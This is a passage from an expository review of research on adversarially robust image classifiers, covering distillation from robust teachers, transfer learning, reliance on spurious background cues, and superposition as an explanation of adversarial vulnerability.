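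The choice of teacher still makes some difference. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) trained ResNet-18 students on attacked CIFAR-100 images, using a mixture of labels and teacher outputs. Without a teacher, the network reached 56.9 per cent accuracy on clean images and 19.7 per cent under AutoAttack. A standard teacher raised clean accuracy to 62.1 per cent and left robustness almost unchanged at 19.6 per cent, while a robust teacher raised robustness to 24.6 per cent and left clean accuracy at 56.9 per cent. These results probably exaggerate the contrast, because Maroto and colleagues tuned training for clean accuracy with standard teachers and for robustness with robust ones.

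### Matching the teacher's gradients

A teacher's output at one image leaves open how that output changes nearby. To supply this information, Shao and colleagues added a third term to the distillation loss:

λ · ‖∇ₓL(student) − ∇ₓL(teacher)‖₂

L is the usual classification loss on the true label, and λ sets the weight of the term. Suppose the student and teacher have the same loss and the same gradient at a photograph, and both losses are linear throughout the perturbation budget. If both losses start at 0.2 and a change within that budget raises the teacher's to 0.5, it also raises the student's to 0.5. Shao and colleagues used this to prove that a perfect student, meaning one whose total loss is zero on every example, is at least as robust as its teacher. No real network can reach zero total loss, because the total includes L, which is zero only if the network gives the correct class a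 probability of exactly 1.

They also derived a bound that needs neither assumption. On a perturbed image, the student's and teacher's losses differ by at most the sum of

- each network's departure from linearity within the budget,
- both losses on the clean image, and
- the budget times the distance between the two gradients.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the gradient-matched student's departure from linearity was 4.9, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the bound allows the student to be badly wrong where the teacher is right. Its terms did follow the expected trend, with a departure of 21.7 for a standard network and 10.3 after ordinary distillation.

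Gradient matching raised the ImageNet student's accuracy under attack from 1.5 to 37.5 per cent but lowered its clean accuracy from 66.3 to 54.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under an 8/255 attack from 6.0 to 17.8 per cent and also raised clean accuracy slightly. Neither student trained on attacked images.

It's less clear that this robustness came from the teacher. Shao and colleagues also used teachers that were standard vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions. One of them classified 6.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.003, but its gradient-matched ResNet-18 student classified 25.0 per cent correctly. The student therefore can't have copied all of its robustness from the teacher. Matching the teacher's small gradient may simply have kept the student's own gradient small. Testing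 whether the content of the gradients matters would require a comparison with meaningless targets, as it would for Ganz and colleagues' aligned networks.

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, report that matching gradients directly is ineffective in adversarial distillation. They instead compare the outputs f on either side of an image:

f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ≈ 2 · ∇f(x) · δ

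where δ is the perturbation that the attack has just found. Their extra loss measures the mismatch between the student's difference and the teacher's. If the teacher's score for "cat" falls from 5 to 4 between the two points and the student's falls from 5.5 to 2.5, the student is three times as sensitive along δ as it should be, even if both networks still answer "cat". The approximation works because robust networks are close to linear over such distances. For three robust CIFAR-100 teachers, random noise of size 8/255 produced outputs that differed from the linear prediction by only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. Each comparison covers a single direction, but δ keeps changing as training proceeds.

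With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, adding the extra loss to Goldblum and colleagues' method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.8 to 28.8 per cent, and adding it to the best existing method raised accuracy from 28.1 to 30.3 per cent. The most informative test added it to plain adversarial training, so the student learned about the teacher only through these differences. Accuracy under attack rose from 18.9 to 29.2 per cent, and clean accuracy from 55.8 to 60.8 per cent. A penalty that only shrinks gradients would not obviously improve clean accuracy by five points, though some of the gain may come from less overfitting.

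These experiments don't establish that students inherit perceptually aligned gradients. Lee and colleagues mention the readable gradients of robust networks as a motivation, but they judge their students by accuracy, with and without attacks. Shao and colleagues come closest to testing this by measuring the distance between a CIFAR-10 student's gradients and its teacher's. The distance was 4.10 for a standard network trained without the teacher, 1.96 after ordinary distillation and 0.59 after gradient matching.

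The student's gradient can get closer to the teacher's without looking more like it. If the teacher's gradient has length 0.5 and the student's has length 4 and is at right angles to it, the distance between them is 4.03. Shrinking the student's gradient to length 0.1 reduces the distance to 0.51, but the two are still at right angles. The angle between the gradients would be more informative than the distance. A direct test would be to change images along the student's gradient, with a large perturbation budget, and ask people what they see. Aggarwal and colleagues found readable gradients in networks with little robustness, so a student that classifies 40 per cent of attacked images correctly may well have them too.

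### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In adversarial distillation, a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung, in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks for each of several architectures, with ten random seeds for each of two kinds of adversarial training and four distillation teachers. All 60 MobileNetV2 networks, each taken at its most robust stage, got the same 8,979 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong. The count was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large wide residual network. Since bigger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones can't, mistaken labels don't explain most of these failures.

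Their mathematical model divides each input into patches, one of which contains a signal and the rest random noise. For most inputs the signal is α·y·u, and for a few it is α·y·v, where y is the label (+1 or −1), α is the strength of the signal, and u and v are perpendicular directions. Both features are robust because α exceeds the size of the largest perturbation the attacker can make. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to v, so it can learn u but cannot respond to v.

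Both teachers are robust, and both are confident about inputs that contain u. The "good" teacher doesn't use v, so it gives each class a probability of one half when v is the only signal. The "bad" teacher uses v and is confident about those inputs too. It is the better classifier, and "bad" refers only to its effect on this student.

A small example shows what the two soft labels do. Suppose u is the outline of a bird's wing and v the shape of its beak, and that one training picture shows only the beak, in front of some twigs. Let z be the student's score for the correct class and q the probability the teacher gives that class. The derivative of the loss shows that each training step pushes z upwards in proportion to

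q − 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The student can't represent the beak, so z is 0 and the second term is 0.5.

| Source of the target | q | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Good teacher (score 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly confident teacher (score 1) | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| Bad teacher (score 5) | 0.993 | 0.493 |
| True label | 1 | 0.5 |

The bad teacher's soft label gives almost as strong a training signal as the true label. The student can fit that label only through the patches it sees, so it begins to associate these twigs with birds. In Lee and Chung's network, the change in a weight grows with the square of that weight's current response, so memorisation starts slowly and then accelerates. An attacker can then use the memorised twig pattern to change the student's answer on other pictures, including ones with a clearly visible wing.

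Lee and Chung proved that, with high probability, the student learns u from either teacher. On new inputs that all contain u, the student's error under attack tends to zero with the good teacher but is at least about one half with the bad teacher, even though the student has learned the right feature for these inputs. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way when the data include even a small number of unlearnable inputs, and succeeds when they include none. The guarantee for the good teacher holds only for a limited training time, though this is longer than the bad teacher's student takes to memorise noise.

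The proof assumes that the student cannot represent v at all, and it requires the bad teacher's confidence to grow with the number of input dimensions. A real student might represent the beak weakly and still learn something useful from a confident teacher.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20 per cent of a ResNet-18's learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share rose, overfitting got worse with adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but hardly changed with an uncertain one. They also compared two publicly available robust teachers across five distillation methods, measuring each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on the unlearnable images. This entropy is 0 when the teacher is certain and 2.3 when it rates all ten classes equally likely. Students of the teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and finished 7.2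 points below their peak robustness in training. Students of the other teacher, with an entropy of 1.882, averaged 50.6 per cent and finished 0.5 points below their peak. Across a wider set of teachers, this entropy predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with the student's.

However, the two teachers also differ in architecture and training, and a teacher that is unsure about unlearnable images may be less confident in general. Flattening one teacher's outputs on only those images would separate the two explanations. Another of Lee and Chung's comparisons comes closer to isolating the cause because it uses the same teacher at different points in training. The early teacher reduced the student's overfitting, while the final teacher, which had itself overfitted, made it worse. Maroto and colleagues also got the most robust students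 from teachers whose training they had stopped early.

The account makes failed transfer hard to interpret, because a teacher may have robust features that its student can't represent. It may also apply to Goldblum and colleagues' wide teachers, which passed on less robustness than a smaller network did. However, the theorem concerns students trained on attacked images, and Goldblum and colleagues' students were trained only on clean ones.

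### Students with a proof of robustness

Capacity is less of a problem when teacher and student have the same architecture, as in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). The teachers had ordinary adversarial training, but the students had to be certifiable, meaning a verification program can prove their answers correct for every perturbation within the budget. Training for this usually lowers accuracy considerably.

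One ingredient of the method is an interval for each of the student's activations, from the lowest value lᵢ to the highest value uᵢ that any allowed perturbation could produce. If tᵢ is the teacher's activation for the clean image, the distillation loss is

Σᵢ max{ (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² }

For a teacher activation of 2 and a student interval from 1 to 4, the contribution is 4. Narrowing the interval to between 1.5 and 2.5 reduces the contribution to 0.25. The full method shrinks the student's intervals towards its activations on an attacked image, by an amount that depends on the task.

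Over six runs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent, accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.0 to 70.6 per cent, and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. The teacher was 88.2 per cent accurate on clean images, but the verifier could certify only 1.2 per cent of its answers on 500 test images, compared with 64.4 per cent for one of the students. The students' provable robustness therefore came mainly from the certified training loss, and the teacher improved accuracy modestly. De Palma reports that standard teachers gave worse results, which suggests that the robustness of the teacher's representation matters. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was statistically clear.

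### What standard teachers pass on

The remaining experiments used teachers without adversarial training, so they can't show that robust features pass to a student. They do help establish how much distillation can transmit besides the labels.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a student inherits its teacher's particular weaknesses. They altered 5,000 ImageNet test images to fool a standard ResNet-50 and kept the ones that succeeded. Of these, 44.2 per cent also fooled an independently trained ResNet-18, while between 48 and 52 per cent fooled ResNet-18 students of the ResNet-50, depending on the distillation method. To check whether the students were simply more fragile in general, they ran a control with a different pair of networks, using images made to fool an unrelated third network. Those images fooled distilled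 and independently trained networks about equally often.

The effect is small, and it disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network. Still, the students had never seen the teacher's gradients or any attacked images. They also trained partly on true labels, which in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments nearly eliminated the robustness that students inherited. True labels presumably interfere less with inheritance here, because a standard teacher's fragile features help to predict them.

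Ojha and colleagues found a larger effect with colour. They trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours, and it gave the same answer before and after a colour change for 92.5 per cent of test images. A student trained independently on normal colours did so for 71.3 per cent, and a student trained to match the teacher's outputs, also on normal colours only, did so for 82.1 per cent. The second student's figure dropped considerably when the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, so the distillation procedure alone doesn't explain the gain. Ojha and colleagues suggest that outputs indicate how far each image lies from the teacher's decision boundaries, and that a student which matches them on many images ends up with similar boundaries.

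In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared features more directly. They trained 20 standard ResNet-152 teachers, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-18 networks without a teacher, all on CIFAR-100. They reduced each network's representation to its 50 main directions of variation and grouped directions from different networks that rose and fell together across images. By this measure, the students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the networks trained without a teacher shared 96. As with CKA, different features that tend to occur together can inflate these counts.

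Kang and Kim also report that students use about 60 features per image and undistilled networks about 71, and conclude that distillation teaches a more compact set. But they count a feature as active if any of the 20 networks uses it, so the total would also be lower if each student used as many features as an undistilled network but the students were more similar to one another. The result would then be evidence that a teacher reduces underspecification.

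Two studies look at explanations, meaning heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a standard ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 under five settings. In some settings, coarse heat maps stayed on the object about as well as before or slightly better, but one pixel-level measure got worse in all five. This is weak evidence about whether students inherit their teacher's explanations, because they compared the maps with the object's outline rather than with the teacher's maps, and their students started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

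A student can also learn to match its teacher's heat maps directly. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) added a loss equal to one minus the cosine between the two maps. With only 50 ImageNet images per class, this loss raised the share of test images on which a ResNet-18 student agreed with its ResNet-34 teacher from 55.5 to 61.7 per cent. With the full training set, agreement rose only from 81.2 to 81.6 per cent, so the maps add most when the data leave more of the teacher's behaviour undetermined.

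In another experiment they used bird photographs in which the background almost always matched the class, so a student could rely on either the bird or the background. The teacher had learned, with extra guidance, to look at the bird. Students that matched both its outputs and its heat maps did better on test photographs with the backgrounds reversed. Ojha and colleagues found that an otherwise fair student can also inherit the biases of an unfair teacher.

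## Robust representations on new tasks and altered images

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one dataset, the source, for a different task, the target, whereas in distillation the student learns the same task as its teacher. Features that depend on quirks of the source photographs should help little on the target, so transfer tests how general a network's features are.

Researchers commonly transfer a trained network to a new task in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they keep the network's weights fixed, compute its representation of each target image, and train only a new linear classifier on those representations. The result depends on what the representation already contains. In full-network transfer, they replace the classifier and continue training every weight on the target images. This usually gives higher accuracy but reveals less about the original representation,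 because the network can learn new features.

### Less accurate networks that transfer better

Standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better, so one might expect robust networks, which are less accurate, to transfer badly. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by training ResNets of four sizes on ImageNet with various ℓ2 budgets and transferring them to twelve other datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on eight of these datasets, averaged over ten runs, using the best architecture and, for robust networks, the best budget.

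| Target dataset | New classifier, robust | New classifier, standard | Whole network, robust | Whole network, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 81.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 60.1 | 89.2 | 86.2 |
| Cars | 51.4 | 44.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 44.2 | 38.5 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Food | 69.3 | 65.7 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Scenes | 58.8 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Flowers | 92.1 | 91.8 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
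| Pets | 92.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

When only a new classifier was trained, the robust networks did at least slightly better than standard ones on all twelve datasets, and far better on the two CIFAR sets. Retraining the whole network reduced most of the differences to about a point or less. The comparison slightly favours robust networks, because Salman and colleagues could pick the best of several budgets for each dataset. But they chose the budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy using another, so lucky runs don't explain the gains.

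Among six architectures trained with the same budget of 3, those that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 after transfer. But the least accurate of them scored 41.0 per cent on ImageNet and 96.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, while a standard network with the same architecture scored 61.0 and 95.6 per cent. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, and that robust training trades some accuracy for robustness. They leave open why robustness helps. Terzi and colleagues, in their study of information in the weights, also found that adversarial training can improve transfer with a linear classifier.

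In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied how the advantage depends on the amount of target data. They used four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet: a standard one, one with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and two with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They retrained the classifier and up to the last nine blocks of layers on between 100 and 25,600 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of clothing pictures or one of three sets of digits or characters. The ℓ2 network transferred best. Its lead over the standard network was largest with few target images, and on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

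A source network trained with random noise also transferred better than the standard one, though not as well as the adversarially trained ones. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't require worst-case perturbations.

Utrera and colleagues also estimated which training images most influenced the prediction for each CIFAR-10 test image. With the robust source network, the most influential image had the same label as the test image 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the standard one, although the two networks' accuracies differed by only about five percentage points. The robust network seems to rely more than the standard one on a picture's resemblance to other pictures of the same thing.

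According to Utrera and colleagues, an earlier study, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), found the opposite effect on accuracy, with a robust ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 5 transferring less accurately to the CIFAR datasets than a standard one. That study focused mainly on transferring robustness to the new task. Utrera and colleagues attribute the different results to the constraint, since their own robust network had an ℓ2 budget of 3.

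### Why the best budget depends on the task

Salman and colleagues got the best results with budgets of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but most other datasets needed budgets about ten times smaller. They suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the details separating the classes are. Suppose two classes differ only by δ in the value of one pixel. A standard network can learn to use that pixel however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size ε will miss the difference if δ is below ε.

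CIFAR images have an advantage here because they are small and researchers enlarge them before transfer. When a 32-by-32 image is enlarged to 224 by 224, each pixel becomes a block of 49, so a change of δ in one original pixel has an ℓ2 size of about 7δ. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to only about 0.43 on the original, close to the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used when they trained on CIFAR-10 directly.

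To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the budget in almost the same way on every dataset as it had on CIFAR. This is good evidence that image resolution affects which budget works best. It also suggests that the large CIFAR gains in the table arise partly because the enlarged images are blurry and lack the fine detail a standard network is trained on.

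Utrera and colleagues instead explain the best budget by the target dataset's similarity to ImageNet. The CIFAR datasets did better with the smaller of the two ℓ∞ budgets tested, which they attribute to low-level ImageNet features that a larger budget would destroy. Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR needed unusually large budgets, but they mostly compared it with larger photographs, whereas all of Utrera and colleagues' target images were small. Both findings could hold if resolution sets the general range for the budget and similarity to ImageNet matters within that range.

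Both studies date from 2020 and used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers or to networks trained on much larger image collections. However, Salman and colleagues found that robust ResNets kept transferring better as they got wider, while standard ones levelled off or got worse, so the advantage may not be limited to small networks.

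### Shape and texture

Standard ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects more by texture than by shape, whereas people do the reverse. Researchers can measure this with Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that replaces the original textures, such as a cat's fur, but keeps the objects' outlines.

Utrera and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks on stylised images without further training. The robust one labelled 20.1 per cent correctly and the standard one 11.4 per cent. After fine-tuning on stylised images, the figures were 64.2 and 36.1 per cent. The robust network evidently depends less on texture, but it is still far from recognising shapes as people do, since it mislabelled about four in five stylised images before fine-tuning.

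They also transferred both networks to Caltech-101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, after removing fine detail. With the resolution reduced to 32 by 32, the robust network scored 83.7 per cent and the standard one 79.1. With only the highest spatial frequencies removed, the scores were 85.3 and 80.7 per cent. Not all of the gap comes from the missing detail, because robust networks also transfer better to the unaltered pictures, by between 0.8 and 2.5 points in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

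Ignoring texture doesn't seem to be the main reason that robust networks transfer well. Salman and colleagues also transferred networks that had learned to ignore texture by training on Stylized ImageNet, without any attacks. These networks did worse than the robust ones on every dataset compared. Training against texture also gives little robustness. In Utrera and colleagues' tests, adding stylised images to the training data raised a standard network's accuracy under a three-step attack from 34.7 to 38.5 per cent, and training on stylised images alone lowered it to 25.5 per cent.

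### Why robust training can favour the background

In the earlier example of an aeroplane against the sky, the robustness constraint wrongly favoured the sky over the aeroplane. This can happen because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 cannot turn a blue sky into a green field but can damage finer features of the aeroplane.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked this out for a linear model that predicts a number. Some of its inputs are core features, which determine the number, and others are spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. They proved that the expected loss under attack is

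L(θ) = c₂ · σ² + (c₁ · σ + ε · ‖θ‖_q)²

where θ is the list of weights, σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to σ². The term ‖θ‖_q is the size of the weights, and how one measures it depends on the attack. For an ℓ2 attack it is the ℓ2 norm, for an ℓ∞ attack the sum of their absolute values, and for an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total change, the largest absolute weight.

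Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes nearly the same predictions as one that puts 0.5 on each. But the second model's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 0.71 rather than 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can shift its output only 71 per cent as far. Adversarial training therefore favours using both features, even though only the core feature determines the answer.

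Splitting the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack, because 0.5 + 0.5 is still 1. Relying on the spurious feature does help if it has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives almost the same predictions, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the output by only a third as much. The sky behind an aeroplane is plausibly a feature of this kind.

In simulations with two core and three spurious features, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, this share rose with the budget only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core features.

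Moayeri and colleagues also constructed an example in which a spurious cue makes an image classifier more robust. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green by raising the red or green channel by 0.25 of the pixel range. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate an ordinary ResNet-18 was on similarly tinted test images. Its accuracy under attack improved by up to four times as much as its clean accuracy. A tint of 0.25 is about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget could not remove it.

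### How much trained networks rely on backgrounds

The linear model treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which suits an object's background better than, say, its colour. To see whether real networks behave like the linear model, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty of the robust ResNets that Salman and colleagues published. Half had ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5, and half ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

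One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset made by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The experimenters compared accuracy on backgrounds from other pictures of the same class with accuracy on backgrounds from random pictures. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than the standard network with the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy, and a robust one with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9 per cent.

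A second test used Waterbirds, in which 95 per cent of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each network's representations and tested it on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy dropped more on mismatched backgrounds for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than it did for the standard network.

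Low accuracy may explain some of this reliance on backgrounds. The ResNet-50 with a budget of 5 classifies only 56.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8 per cent for the standard one, and a network that is worse at recognising objects may rely more on the background. Low accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nearly all the ℓ2 networks showed the effect on ImageNet-9, including at least one with a budget of 0.25, which lowers accuracy by only about two points.

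Moayeri and colleagues also measured the share of ImageNet accuracy that the networks kept on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. Robust and standard networks kept about the same share on ImageNet-C, where the damage affects both object and background. Robust networks kept a smaller share than standard ones on ObjectNet, but this is weaker evidence about backgrounds because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects.

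The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training. In some tests on a wider ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

These results make good transfer harder to interpret. In most transfer experiments, the test pictures come from the same dataset as the new task's training pictures, so backgrounds that correlate with a label in training also correlate with it in testing. A representation that keeps more information about backgrounds could raise accuracy on such a test. In a dataset of scenes, the label describes the background itself.

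### Finding spurious cues with a robust network

Robust networks can also help people find spurious cues, because people can often see what a robust network's activations respond to. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used a robust ResNet-50 to explain the mistakes of a standard one. For each class, they looked for activations in the robust network that were associated with the standard network's errors.

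One of these activations responded to the buckles on purses. The standard network misclassified 30.9 per cent of all purse photographs. When the buckle activation was low, the error rate was 41.8 per cent, which implies about 21 per cent for the rest. Because buckles are part of purses, Singla and colleagues describe this as too much emphasis on a real feature. The result is a correlation, and purses without buckles might be harder to recognise for other reasons. The method also finds only cues associated with errors, so it misses any irrelevant cue that leads the network to the correct answer.

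In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) removed that restriction. Their procedure starts with an activation in a robust network, then uses human judgement to produce a set of marked photographs.

1. Run the ImageNet training images through a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and record its representation of each image.
2. For one class, average each activation over the images that the network assigns to that class, and multiply the average by the classifier's weight from that activation to the class. An average of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1. Keep the five activations with the largest contributions.
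3. For each of the five, find the five images in the class that activate it most. Add heat maps showing where in each image the activation is strongest, and versions of the images altered to increase the activation.
4. Show all of these to five online workers, who decide whether the pattern is part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most choose one of the last two, the activation counts as spurious for that class.
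5. Take the 65 training images of the class that activate it most, and use the heat maps to mark where the pattern appears in each.

The altered images help when a heat map is ambiguous. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Altering the image to increase the activation added more wires, so the activation was responding to the wires.

Singla and Feizi applied the procedure to five activations for each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 class-activation pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), they judged all five activations spurious. In a second survey, workers compared the most and least strongly activating of the 65 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious activations, they agreed that the heat maps marked the same thing in both.

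The figure of 160 is not an estimate for all of ImageNet, because many of the classes studied were especially easy or hard for networks to classify. It also covers only five of the many activations for each class, and spurious ones were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three.

### Checking the cues in standard networks

An ℓ2-trained network may rely on backgrounds more than a standard network, so cues found by studying it may not matter to a standard one. Singla and Feizi tested whether they do by adding random noise to the marked part of each photograph and measuring the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50.

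The clearest case was the drake, a male duck. The standard network labelled 95.4 per cent of the selected drake photographs correctly. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for any one core region, such as the head. Water covers more of the picture than the head, so it received more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the total amounts similar.

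This confirms that the standard network uses the water, at least in photographs where the cue is strong, which are the ones the procedure selects. The result for the other classes is less striking. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious cue, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most important spurious cue with the least important part of the object. On average, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious regions as from noise on the object.

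The procedure can find only cues that the robust network represents, so it misses any faint patterns that only standard networks use. It also misses cues that a heat map cannot show, such as a person's gender.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested whether a cue matters more strictly, by looking for pictures that contain the cue without the object. They found that the cue alone could be enough for a classifier to predict the class, such as "duck" for an ordinary picture of water. Adding noise to the water is a weaker test, because it might mislead a network simply by being unusual. They collected the pictures in a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, on which researchers can test any ImageNet classifier.

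Finding cues without human labels remains difficult. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method that automatically groups a network's heat maps. It worked poorly on complex cues and on datasets in which few images lacked the cue. Adding counterfactual images to the training data was the most consistent of the methods they compared for correcting a network afterwards. When almost every validation image contained the cue, they could not reliably tell which corrected network was best.

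## Taking robust networks apart with sparse autoencoders and circuits

Singla and Feizi studied a robust network one activation at a time. This is harder in a standard network, where one activation may respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. A layer may encode more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition, so that the features share activations and interfere with one another. If robust training reduces superposition, that might explain both why robust networks resist attacks and why people find their activations easier to read.

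In this line of work, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so a single feature can involve many activations. Ilyas and colleagues instead treated each activation as one feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations but the network needs three features: ears, wheels and water. The layer can give them directions at 120 degrees to one another, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Its representation of a picture is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the picture. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the others, so the reading for ears is

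ears − 0.5 · wheels − 0.5 · water

A ReLU then turns negative readings into zero. If a picture contains ears at strength 0.5 and nothing else, the readings are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0 and 0. The layer therefore makes no error when only one feature is present. When ears and wheels are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5.

An attacker can use this interference. Adding faint wheels and faint water, each at strength 0.15, lowers the ears reading from 0.5 to 0.35 although the ears have not changed. The wheels and water readings stay at zero. If the attacker also weakens the ears by 0.15, the ears reading falls to 0.2. The total drop is 0.3, twice the largest drop possible with the same ℓ∞ budget if each feature had its own dimension.

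The effect grows with the number of features. If n features of equal length spread evenly over m dimensions, an ℓ2 attacker can move a reading √(n/m) times as far as it could without interference. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2 times as far.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Their toy network receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it, and tries to reproduce it:

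h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. When networks were trained to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. With every feature always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. With each feature absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five in a pentagon. Any two features then occur together in only 1 per cent of inputs, so interference rarely does any harm. Without the ReLU, storing extra features is never worthwhile.

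### Changing superposition to change robustness

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues also worked out the best attack on each output of these networks, and linked the networks' vulnerability to superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated this experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of dimensions. A feature that the network represents fully adds about 1 to the sum, so 60 such features in 20 dimensions give a value of 3. Across networks trained at different sparsities, the correlation between this value and vulnerability was about 0.99.

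Their main tests used a more ordinary attack, which adds a little noise and takes one gradient step, with an ℓ2 budget of 10 per cent of the average input's length. They varied the share of inputs containing each feature from 100 to 10 per cent. As features became rarer, superposition and vulnerability rose, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair interferes with only one other, which may explain the dip.

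Changing sparsity also changes the data, so the networks received different inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks trained on sparse data look more robust, but they found the opposite.

They then tested whether adversarial training changes superposition by training the toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At any given sparsity, this made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

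Their measure doesn't distinguish dropped features from shorter ones. If adversarial training shortened every column of W by 10 per cent, the value would fall by 19 per cent even though no features were lost and no angles changed.
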